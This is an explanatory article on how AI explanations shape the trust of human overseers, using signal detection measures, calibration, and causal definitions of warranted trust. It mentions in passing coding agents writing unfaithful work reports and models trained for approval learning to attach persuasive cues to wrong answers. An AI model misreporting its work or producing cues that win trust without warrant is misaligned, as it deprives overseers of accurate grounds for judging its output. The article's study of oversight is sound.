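# How AI explanations affect the trust of the people who oversee AI, and how to tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust

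## Overseers, explanations and trust

Many AI systems give a reason along with an answer. A program that classifies a mole as cancerous may highlight the part of the photograph that most influenced the result, and a chatbot may add a paragraph defending the option it picked. The people who supervise these systems use these explanations to decide which answers to accept. An explanation improves that decision if it makes right answers look sounder than wrong ones. But it can also make every answer look sounder, which leads people to accept more errors along with more right answers. Researchers studied versions of this problem in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed.

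An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or correct an AI system's output. An explanation is anything presented with the output as the reason for it. Overseers differ a lot in how much they can check for themselves.

A dermatologist who examines a photograph of a skin lesion before seeing an AI system's diagnosis can check that diagnosis against her own training, and a mistake in either direction harms the patient. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten collections of human decisions made with AI advice, four of them medical. In the one skin-cancer collection that included explanations, dermatologists who saw explained advice were no more accurate than those who saw the advice alone.

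A rater who scores a chatbot's answers is often in a worse position. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, put people in roughly this position. Participants read a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Many of the questions came from academic and professional subjects in which laypeople score near chance, so participants had little besides the text to judge by. The models, all now old, got between 50 and 63 percent of the selected questions right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the probability that the answers were right.

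Software agents give engineers a lot to oversee. An agent plans a task, runs tools and edits code over many steps, and somebody has to answer for the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the authors' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed what it had done. The developers found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Engineers must also oversee more than code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent can run a command or read a password without leaving any mark in the code change, and that people often pay little attention to the prompts that ask their permission.

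### What overseers see

The oldest kind of explanation in this literature marks the parts of the input that mattered most, for example with a heat map over a scan or coloured words in a hotel review. Two well-known methods for this are LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case, and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over an image. Both work after the fact, on a system whose inner workings stay opaque. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the simple stand-in matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the stand-in. So the highlights either depart from what the model computed or match it to an unknown degree.

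Language models can write their own explanations. The easiest kind to produce is a rationale written after the answer. In their multiple-choice experiments, for example, Steyvers and colleagues first identified the option to which the model gave the highest probability, then prompted the model again to explain that option. The second prompt produces a fluent paragraph whether the option is right or wrong.

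A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Because it comes first, it may have shaped the answer, which a rationale written afterward cannot have done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that overseers may not see the whole trace. Several of the practitioners skipped the displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

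An agent's trace also includes every tool call and its result, and many agents finish with a short report on what they did. The report summarises the trace, so it is one step further from the work itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found plain traces cumbersome to verify. An interface built to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. On a smaller scale, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a programmer who relied on a comment describing behaviour that the code did not contain.

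### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The research literature distinguishes trust from reliance, though in everyday speech "trusting" a system covers both. Trust is the overseer's belief that the AI will do what is expected of it, held while something is at risk. The most widely used definition comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It describes trust as an attitude that requires uncertainty and vulnerability, so someone with nothing to lose has no need to trust. Reliance is what the overseer does with the AI's output, such as when a doctor adopts its diagnosis or an engineer merges its code.

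Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes too long, and an engineer with a deadline may merge code she does not much trust. Trust and reliance therefore need to be measured differently. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) propose measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observation, for example by counting how often people switch to the AI's recommendation. On their view, a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust.

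Trustworthiness is a property of the AI system, regardless of what people think of it. Overseers can't observe it directly, so they rely on cues, including explanations. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By the same logic, distrust is warranted when the system's untrustworthiness causes it. Distrust may need to be measured separately. When Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI on the field's most common trust questionnaire, separate scales for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a single scale running from one to the other.

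### From autopilots to explainable AI

These distinctions come from human factors, the study of people working with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when people stop monitoring it or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

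Automation bias is the related tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information from other sources. It leads people to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine did not flag them (errors of omission).

More trust cannot be the goal, because misuse and disuse both do harm. Lee and See wrote, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability, and "resolution" for how much trust changes when capability changes. An operator whose trust is right on average may still have poor resolution, trusting the machine about equally where it does well and where it fails.

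They advised designers, among other things, to show how the automation works by revealing intermediate results in a form that operators can understand. This advice already reflects the hope behind explainable AI, that a person who sees the process will know when to go along with it. But the same review also includes a cautionary finding that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

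Explainable AI became an organised field in 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme to fund it, with users' trust as a central objective. In the same year, the European Union adopted a data-protection law that many read as granting a right to explanation. Critics have since come to think that explanations mainly raise acceptance, and some have given up on the project. Afroogh and colleagues collect verdicts on the field that range from "in trouble" to "dead", and would rather have qualified experts verify a system's outputs than have the system explain them. By their definitions, such explanations aim to build trust and are often unfaithful, meaning that they do not describe what produced the answer. The trust they build may therefore not match the quality of the answer.

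### One hundred answers

An explanation can seem to help an overseer when it doesn't. In a made-up example, an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The overseer judges all 100 answers without explanations, then judges a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 49 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
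| Correct judgements (of 100) | 64 | 69 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 77% | 72% |

A judgement is correct if the overseer accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The overseer made 64 correct judgements (49 + 15) without explanations and 69 (63 + 6) with them, but accepting all 100 answers unread would have scored 70. With explanations, the overseer accepted 14 more right answers but also 9 more wrong ones. The explanations were therefore a net benefit only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

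A count of correct judgements combines an overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with their general willingness to accept answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory assumes that each answer gives the overseer some impression of soundness, and that the overseer accepts any answer whose impression passes a cut-off. Right answers tend to make a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Two proportions describe the overseer's behaviour. The hit rate H is the share of right answers accepted (0.70 without explanations, 0.90 with them), and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers accepted (0.50 without explanations, 0.80 with them).

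Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, d-prime, is the distance between the average impression of a right answer and that of a wrong one, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. Without explanations, d′ is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52, and with them it is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44.

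Leniency is the overseer's general readiness to accept, whether the answer is right or wrong. The measure is c, the position of the cut-off relative to the neutral point midway between the two averages:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In this sign convention, a negative c means a lean towards accepting. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) uses the same convention. In the example, c drops from −0.26 to −1.06, which accounts for nearly all of the change. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.52 while the hit rate rose to 0.90, the overseer would have let through about 23 wrong answers instead of 24.

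Radiologists learned early why it is useful to distinguish leniency from skill. In 1949 the president of a radiologists' society reported that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement was puzzling until researchers traced part of it to differences in leniency rather than skill. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the remedy, in which radiologists read every image with a lenient cut-off and then reread the positive ones with a strict cut-off.

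The 0.08 drop in d′ deserves less weight because, with so few answers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4. The formula also assumes that the overseer's impressions of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, which accept-or-reject decisions alone cannot test. If the widths differ, a change in leniency alone can change d′. The safe reading of the example is that the explanations made the overseer much more lenient but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

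If the overseer also states a level of confidence in each answer, two further measures become available. Calibration is the agreement between how often the overseer thinks the AI is right and how often it is. Researchers commonly report its opposite, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, usually weighting each bin by its size:

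ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number overall. Say the overseer puts a 90 percent chance on every accepted answer and 40 percent on every rejected one, in both conditions. Without explanations the average confidence is 72 percent, very close to the true 70. The calibration error is nonetheless 0.15, because the overseer is too sure of the accepted answers, 77 percent of which are right, and too doubtful of the rejected ones, 58 percent of which are right. With explanations the average confidence climbs to 83.5 percent while the AI is no better than before, and the error rises to 0.17.

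The other measure is AUC ("area under the curve"). *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it for a model's confidence as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The same definition applies to a person's confidence.

AUC = C / P

P is the number of pairs made of one right and one wrong answer, here 70 × 30 = 2,100. C is the number of those pairs in which the right answer gets more confidence, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example gives 0.60 without explanations and 0.55 with them. These values are lowered by the many ties that come from having only two confidence levels. Under the bell-curve assumption, we can instead compute AUC from d-prime as Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, which gives 0.64 and 0.62. AUC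 depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so an overseer who added five points to every confidence rating would change the calibration error but not AUC.

Benk and Miller (2026) found a somewhat similar pattern in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, and some had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. People who got a recommendation needed less evidence to report a theme than people who had no AI. Their cut-off (c) was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. Neither sensitivity (d′) nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the cut-off. The parallel is loose because c here measures readiness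 to report a theme, not readiness to accept the AI's answer, and because the experiment didn't test the explanation separately from the uncertainty cues.

Overseers can also be too reluctant to accept an AI's answers. Berger and colleagues compared 16 sets of decisions made with explanations against decisions made with plain advice, and found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or leniency. With plain advice, people whose first judgement differed from the AI's switched to its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, close to the invented overseer's, but a c of about +0.63, a marked lean towards rejecting. In one of the tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. An explanation that only made these people more accepting would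 have raised their accuracy, but it would also have led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

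## What makes trust warranted

Counts of accepted and rejected answers show how much an overseer relies on an AI system, but not why. Two overseers may accept the same 87 answers out of 100, one because she has studied the system's test results and the other because he likes how the interface looks. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a definition that distinguishes these two cases. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, still use it as the meaning of appropriate trust, although they think the field applies the idea to problems it does not fit.

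### Risk, contract and cause

Under this definition, a person can trust an AI only if they see a risk that it will do something they would not want. A loan officer who uses an AI's credit scores faces this risk, because the officer knows that scores are sometimes wrong, and a wrong score can lead to an unpaid loan. Someone who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the AI, so they face no such risk.

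This condition excludes a good deal of research. Jacovi and colleagues sorted seven datasets from a benchmark for explainable language processing by how much effort the task takes a person and whether a mistake would hurt anyone. Only two or three of the seven involved both real effort and possible harm. In their view, asking people whether they trust an AI on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

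Trust also has to be in something particular. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for any behaviour, written down or merely expected, that a person counts on the AI to deliver. Accuracy is one contract, and equal treatment of applicants of different races is another. An AI can fulfil one without fulfilling the other, so "I trust this AI" is incomplete until the speaker names the contract. Philosophers describe trust between people in much the same way, usually as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X (*Trust*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The contract also includes the context, since a model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rare features.

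An AI is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the AI with that contract if they believe it is trustworthy in this respect and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues spell out "causes" in terms of an intervention: somebody could, at least in theory, change the AI's ability to keep the contract and thereby change the person's trust. If no such change would affect the trust, it is unwarranted. (The paper also turns this into a three-step experimental protocol: measure trust, alter the model, measure again.)

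Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both an accurate model and a polished interface, so the two tend to occur together across products, though neither causes the other. Suppose a user trusts the model's predictions because of the interface. If an engineer makes the model worse without changing the interface, the user's trust won't change, so it was unwarranted from the start. If the trust came from the model's performance, the same change would lower it. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

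Research on oversight usually treats reliance as behaviour, but Jacovi and colleagues use the word only for dependence on things to which people attribute no intentions, such as a stool. They follow the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed while mere reliance can only be disappointed. They apply the word "trust" to AI because people tend to treat AI systems as if they had intentions.

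### Reasoning and record

Warranted trust can come from two sources. The first is the AI's reasoning, as the person observes it, and trust from this source is called intrinsic. The person must understand how the AI really reached its decision, and that process must match what they already believe good reasoning on the task looks like. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to a doctor who supports her claims with respectable studies. The patient doesn't need to understand the studies, but must recognise that they are respectable and that they agree with what the doctor says. The person needs some prior belief about good reasoning, but it can be very modest, such as that the number of commas in a text should not influence how a model classifies it. A layperson who can follow every branch of a small decision tree but has no idea whether an expert would decide that way gains no intrinsic trust from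 the tree.

Extrinsic trust comes from the AI's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For AI systems, the evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from real use or scores on a test set. Jacovi and colleagues call this, in essence, trust in the evaluation, so the evaluation must be trustworthy too. The test cases must resemble the cases the overseer will face, the labels must be correct, and a good score must imply that the AI can keep the contract. High average accuracy, for example, is weak evidence that an AI can keep a contract about fairness.

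Explanations mostly provide a basis for intrinsic trust, and both of its conditions are hard to meet with language models. A rationale that the model writes after its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Overseers also often have no firm view of what good reasoning would look like, as with the laypeople who judged answers to academic questions in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

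Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even between honest and rational parties who communicate perfectly. In their model, the explainer goes through its own concepts one at a time, looking for one that the listener also has and that can serve as a bridge to the new idea. If the explainer has N concepts, shares K of them with the listener and can move freely from any concept to any other, the expected number of steps is

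E(T) = N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts, the search takes about 27 steps on average if 10 are shared, and 100 if 2 are shared. Each step takes time, and repeated failures eventually lower the expected benefit of trying again, so both parties may sensibly give up before they find common ground that exists. For a given overlap, the search takes longer when the AI knows more. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will have to trust expert systems based on their record in a particular field, as they trust calculators.

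The model proves that explanation can fail, but not that it often does. Its goal is also demanding, because the listener must be able to connect the new claim to their own knowledge. An overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer needs only some sign that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Looks, luck and averages

Jacovi and colleagues write that when people trust a reliable model for its looks, their trust will not be betrayed but is still unwarranted. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, call trust appropriate when a person's belief about an AI's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. Trust can then be appropriate without being warranted, and they give the example of a shopper won over by a well-designed website. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability,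 interpretability, and transparency research?*, is less consistent. Miller, a co-author of the 2021 definition, repeats that warranted trust must be caused by trustworthiness and not merely coincide with it. Yet his summary table labels all trust in a trustworthy machine as warranted, which would include trust based only on the machine's looks.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. If someone trusts an accurate model because its screen is attractive, their trust is well-grounded, but it is less clear whether it is justified. Reliabilists hold that trust is justified if the process behind it tends to produce accurate beliefs, even if the person can't describe that process. If models with attractive screens tend to be more accurate, choosing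 a model by its screen will work better than chance, and a reliabilist might consider the resulting trust somewhat justified.

A product's looks are useful evidence of its accuracy only while a person is choosing between products. The link between looks and accuracy holds across products, so it doesn't help anyone notice when an update makes one of them less accurate. An overseer who works with the same system for months needs trust that would fall after such an update, as the causal definition requires.

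Trust can also match an AI's reliability by luck. Imagine an overseer who believes that all software is right about 70 percent of the time and who happens to get an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. Her average trust is exactly correct, so Mehrotra and colleagues would count it as appropriate. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, reports that philosophers would not call such trust justified, because she has no indications to support it. The causal definition also rules it out, because she would still have said 70 percent if the AI had been right only half the time. A study that measured her calibration with this one AI would find it perfect.

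An overseer might review 1,000 scored answers, find 70 percent of them right, and be willing to revise that figure if the next thousand were worse. Her trust is warranted and extrinsic. But she has learned nothing that distinguishes one answer from another, so she gives every answer a 70 percent probability of being right. Her calibration error is zero and her AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. AI confidence scores can have the same defect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows datasets in which a model's confidence looks much the same whether the model is right or wrong.

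When a model's confidence discriminates only weakly between its right and wrong answers, lowering its error rate means withholding many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71, about the average in published work. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, the model would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.5, withholding low-confidence answers does not lower the error rate at all. The overseer with the 1,000 scored answers could reject half of the new ones, and 30 percent of the rest would still be wrong.

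Her trust in the system is reasonable. She can use it sensibly where a 30 percent error rate is tolerable and refuse it elsewhere, but she can't oversee it answer by answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an early critique of loose talk about trust, observed that people may care about which examples a model gets right as well as how many.

### How much trust, and in what

The definition of warranted trust requires only that trust would change if the AI changed. Suppose an overseer's confidence slips from 95 to 94 percent when the AI's accuracy drops from 90 to 50 percent. Her trust responded to the drop, so it counts as warranted. Read literally, the definition would even count trust as warranted if it rose as the model got worse, perhaps because the worse model writes longer explanations. Jacovi and colleagues plainly intend trust to rise and fall with the AI's trustworthiness.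 They also concede that simply dividing trust into warranted and unwarranted is unrealistic, since trust is a matter of degree. They respond by dividing trust up by contract, but that doesn't settle how much trust each contract deserves.

The equality that Mehrotra and colleagues require would fill this gap. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring trust during use, has a version that allows some tolerance:

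Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust and M is an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, on the same scale. The person is well calibrated if the gap between them, Δ = H − M, is within a chosen threshold of zero. A positive gap beyond the threshold is over-trust, and a negative one is under-trust. Riskier uses call for a tighter threshold. The sluggish overseer has a gap of 0.05 before the drop in accuracy and 0.44 after it. A small gap isn't enough for trust to be good, however, since the lucky overseer has no gap at all. The amount of trust must also be right because the person is responding to how good the AI is.

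Benk and Sokol object that any such comparison requires someone who can judge which outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly reports that the left path is shorter, so the hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. We can check whether the tool was right about which path is shorter, but perhaps nobody could know in advance which path would keep the hiker safe. The objection is serious for open-ended advice, where a numerical gap between trust and trustworthiness may mean very little. It has much less force for a diagnosis that a biopsy will confirm. The causal condition also withstands the objection better than the numerical one, because an experimenter can deliberately make a model worse without knowing exactly how good it was.

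Another difficulty is that the definition concerns trust in a model, while overseers decide whether to trust individual answers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Unlike a model, a single answer has no capabilities that an engineer could improve or damage; it is only right or wrong.

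An explanation can help an overseer use a model that seemingly nobody should trust to be correct. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, as expected by chance. An explanation then reveals that its errors follow a pattern and that it does better on some kinds of case than on others. In an invented example, a credit model is correct for 90 percent of salaried applicants and 10 percent of self-employed ones, and sees equally many of each. An overseer who knows the pattern can follow the model for the salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed. She will be right 90 percent of the time, even though the model's own accuracy is still 50 percent.

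The explanation in this case makes the model useful by showing where it fails. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the user has access to the patterns that distinguish its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They add that a confidence score could serve the same purpose if it matched the model's accuracy, so the overseer may not need an explanation in words.

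By this standard, "right 70 percent of the time" and "right this time" are separate contracts. The overseer with the 1,000 scored answers has warranted trust in the first, but the average is her only basis for trusting a particular answer. The useful test for a single answer is whether she would have trusted it less if it had been wrong. Her sensitivity measures how far this holds across many answers.

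### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation justifies more trust in an answer if explanations like it accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds, both before and after the overseer sees some feature of the explanation, are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is the share of right answers whose explanations have that feature divided by the share of wrong answers whose explanations have it.

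Take an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, so that the prior odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Suppose that a checkable citation appears with 90 percent of its right answers and 45 percent of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.45 = 2, the posterior odds are 4.67, and the overseer's belief in an answer with a citation should rise to 82 percent. The same result comes from counting 1,000 answers:

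| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 630 | 135 | 82% |
| Without a citation | 70 | 165 | 30% |

If a citation raises belief to 82 percent (top row), its absence must lower belief, here to 30 percent (bottom row). Someone who grows more confident when she sees a citation but no less confident when one is missing will end up with an average confidence above 70 percent, although the AI is no better than before. If an overseer makes both adjustments, the citations help her distinguish right answers, to which she will give an average probability of 77 percent, from wrong ones, to which she will give 53 percent.

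If fluent prose appears equally often with right and wrong answers, as one would expect of a model that writes well about everything, its likelihood ratio is 1, and belief that the answer is right should stay at 70 percent.

An overseer who gives fluency the same weight as the citation will still raise her confidence to 82 percent. The extra 12 points are induced trust, which is trust that an explanation would have added equally if the answer had been wrong. Overreacting to a real cue is a different error. Someone who treats a citation as near-proof and jumps to 95 percent raises her confidence too much, but on average she will still be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

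Twelve percentage points can be enough to reverse a decision. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The overseer should then accept an answer only if the probability that it is right is above 80 percent (odds better than 4 to 1). If she has no cue, she should reject all 1,000 answers, which does 700 units of harm, counting each rejected right answer as one unit. If she accepts only the answers with citations, the harm drops to 610 units (135 × 4 + 70). If all the answers are fluent and she takes fluency for evidence, she accepts everything, and the 300 wrong answers do 1,200 units of harm, more than if she had not used the AI.

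Afroogh and colleagues describe a neuroradiology study in which readers treated GPT-4's detailed, fluent rationales as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendations were wrong. People can also respond to more specific features of an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 percent.

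*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) presents a model in which people judge a system from cues. The accuracy of their judgement depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether people detect them and use them properly. In this model, an overseer who trusts a system too much because of its fluency has detected a cue but used it improperly, by giving it too much weight.

### What real cues are worth

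The likelihood ratio of 2 for the citation in the example is an assumption, and actual citations may be weaker evidence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical questions to three AI models and found that nearly all the papers they cited existed. But of 4,649 citations to real papers, an AI judge rated only 37 percent as fully supporting the claim beside them and 16 percent as pointing to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 11 percent. The study detected no association between wrong-paper citations and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. The test could not establish that the two are independent, but it gives an overseer little reason to infer much about the rest of an answer from one bad citation.

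One possible reason is the way models produce citations. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model can cite a passage whether or not its statement came from there, so a claim can carry a well-formed citation to a passage that wasn't its source.

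Judging an AI tool's accuracy by how many citations it gives may be worse than ignoring the number. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared AI research tools and found that providers whose models cited more had lower factual accuracy. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored between 39 and 59 percent on fact checks, while Claude Opus 4.5, which cited more selectively, scored 77 percent. A buyer who took the number of citations as a sign of accuracy would have chosen a less accurate tool. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a comparison between products does not give the likelihood ratio for a single answer.

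The value of a cue, such as the length of a reasoning trace, can depend heavily on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted several models' solutions to a standard set of maths problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93 percent of the time in its best group, which was somewhat below the middle of the range, and 44 percent of the time in its longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84 percent of the time in its longest group, a few points below its peak. If an overseer had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reject answers with very long traces, most of the Qwen3 answers they rejected would be right.

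Longer reasoning is a particularly poor reason to trust an answer more. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared reasoning traces for the same question, across ten models, and found that longer traces and more reviewing of earlier steps were associated with lower accuracy. The share of steps in failed lines of reasoning predicted correctness better than length did. Someone who takes length as a sign of care will therefore tend to put more trust in answers that are less likely to be correct.

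A real flaw in an AI's reasoning may be only weak evidence that its answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school maths problems with checkable reasoning. On problems like those in training, right answers almost always came with valid traces and wrong answers with invalid ones, so an invalid trace would be close to proof of an error. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of the right answers came with invalid traces. Even if every wrong answer there had an invalid trace, invalid traces would be only about 3.2 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones (1 / 0.316). An overseer who first gave the answer a 50 percent chance of being right should therefore still give it at least a 24 percent chance after finding the flaw.

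Combining several cues takes more care, because they may not be independent. Two independent cues with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply to 4 and raise belief from 70 to 90 percent. But if the model always produces them together, the second adds nothing and belief should rise only to 82 percent. A typical explanation from a language model has a confident tone, numbered steps and technical vocabulary all at once. An overseer who counts each of these separately can become nearly certain because of what is really a single cue, which may be worthless as evidence.

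Overseers can learn a cue's likelihood ratio in only a few ways. An expert may know from experience which mistakes go with which kinds of reasoning. Otherwise, somebody has to score a sample of answers and count how often the cue appears with right and wrong ones. The sample needs to be fairly large because, with only 100 scored answers at the rates in the example, a 95 percent confidence interval for the citation's ratio would run from about 1.3 to 3. An overseer who saw a citation could then reasonably put the chance that the answer is right anywhere from 76 to 87 percent.

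Such a count is a track record for the cue, so even trust that seems to come from reading the AI's reasons may depend on the extrinsic source. The count must meet the same conditions as any other evaluation, including that the scored answers resemble the ones the overseer will face. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) urges developers to choose reliable trustworthiness cues for their users and calls for regulation to prevent malicious use. A developer who chooses such a cue will have to repeat the count for each new version of the model, because training for approval can teach a model to attach the same cue to its wrong answers.

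## Whether more explanation produces more trust

People may accept an AI's answer more readily when it comes with an explanation, and more readily still when the explanation is long. Researchers test the first claim by comparing answers with and without explanations, and the second by varying the length of the explanations. More experiments support the first claim than the second, but neither always holds. In several experiments, explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it.

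### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested whether the mere presence of a reason makes people more likely to comply with a request. Someone asked to go ahead of a person about to use a photocopier, and gave a real reason, no reason, or the empty reason that they had to make copies. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports that people complied less often when they heard no reason, and that the empty reason worked almost as well as the real one. The psychologists thought people were following a script, complying without thinking whenever someone gave a reason. When the favour was bigger, people paid attention, and a real reason worked better than an empty one.

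A placebo explanation of an AI system's answer has the form of an explanation but contains no information about the answer. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) wrote placebo explanations for a program that teaches people when to start drawing a US public pension. One was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The real explanation for the same case was that someone with a long life ahead should file later to get larger monthly payments.

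Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier experiments with placebo explanations, whose results conflict. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that a real explanation made a system that recommends healthy choices seem more trustworthy, and that a placebo had the same effect. Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave a placebo than when it gave no explanation. But in an experiment by Liu, placebos raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw meaningful heat maps differed in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones, so at least some of them were looking at the content.

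In their own experiment, Shymanski and colleagues divided 189 people into three equal groups. Everyone practised on ten pension cases and learned the right answer after each. One group also got real explanations, one got placebo explanations and one got none. All three groups then worked through ten more cases without help. The people who had read real explanations missed the best filing age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for the placebo group and 2.9 for the group with no explanations. The two groups that had read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI, but the placebo group was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group with no explanations.

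Many evaluations of explanations consist of asking users how satisfied they are, but here users' answers did not show whether an explanation had taught them anything. Satisfaction is also different from trust, and these users had nothing to accept or reject because the program had already told them the right answer.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Ordinary explanations do have content, so they could lead people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

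Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In every one, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised, whether they worked without it or with it. So anything that made people defer to the AI more would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes.

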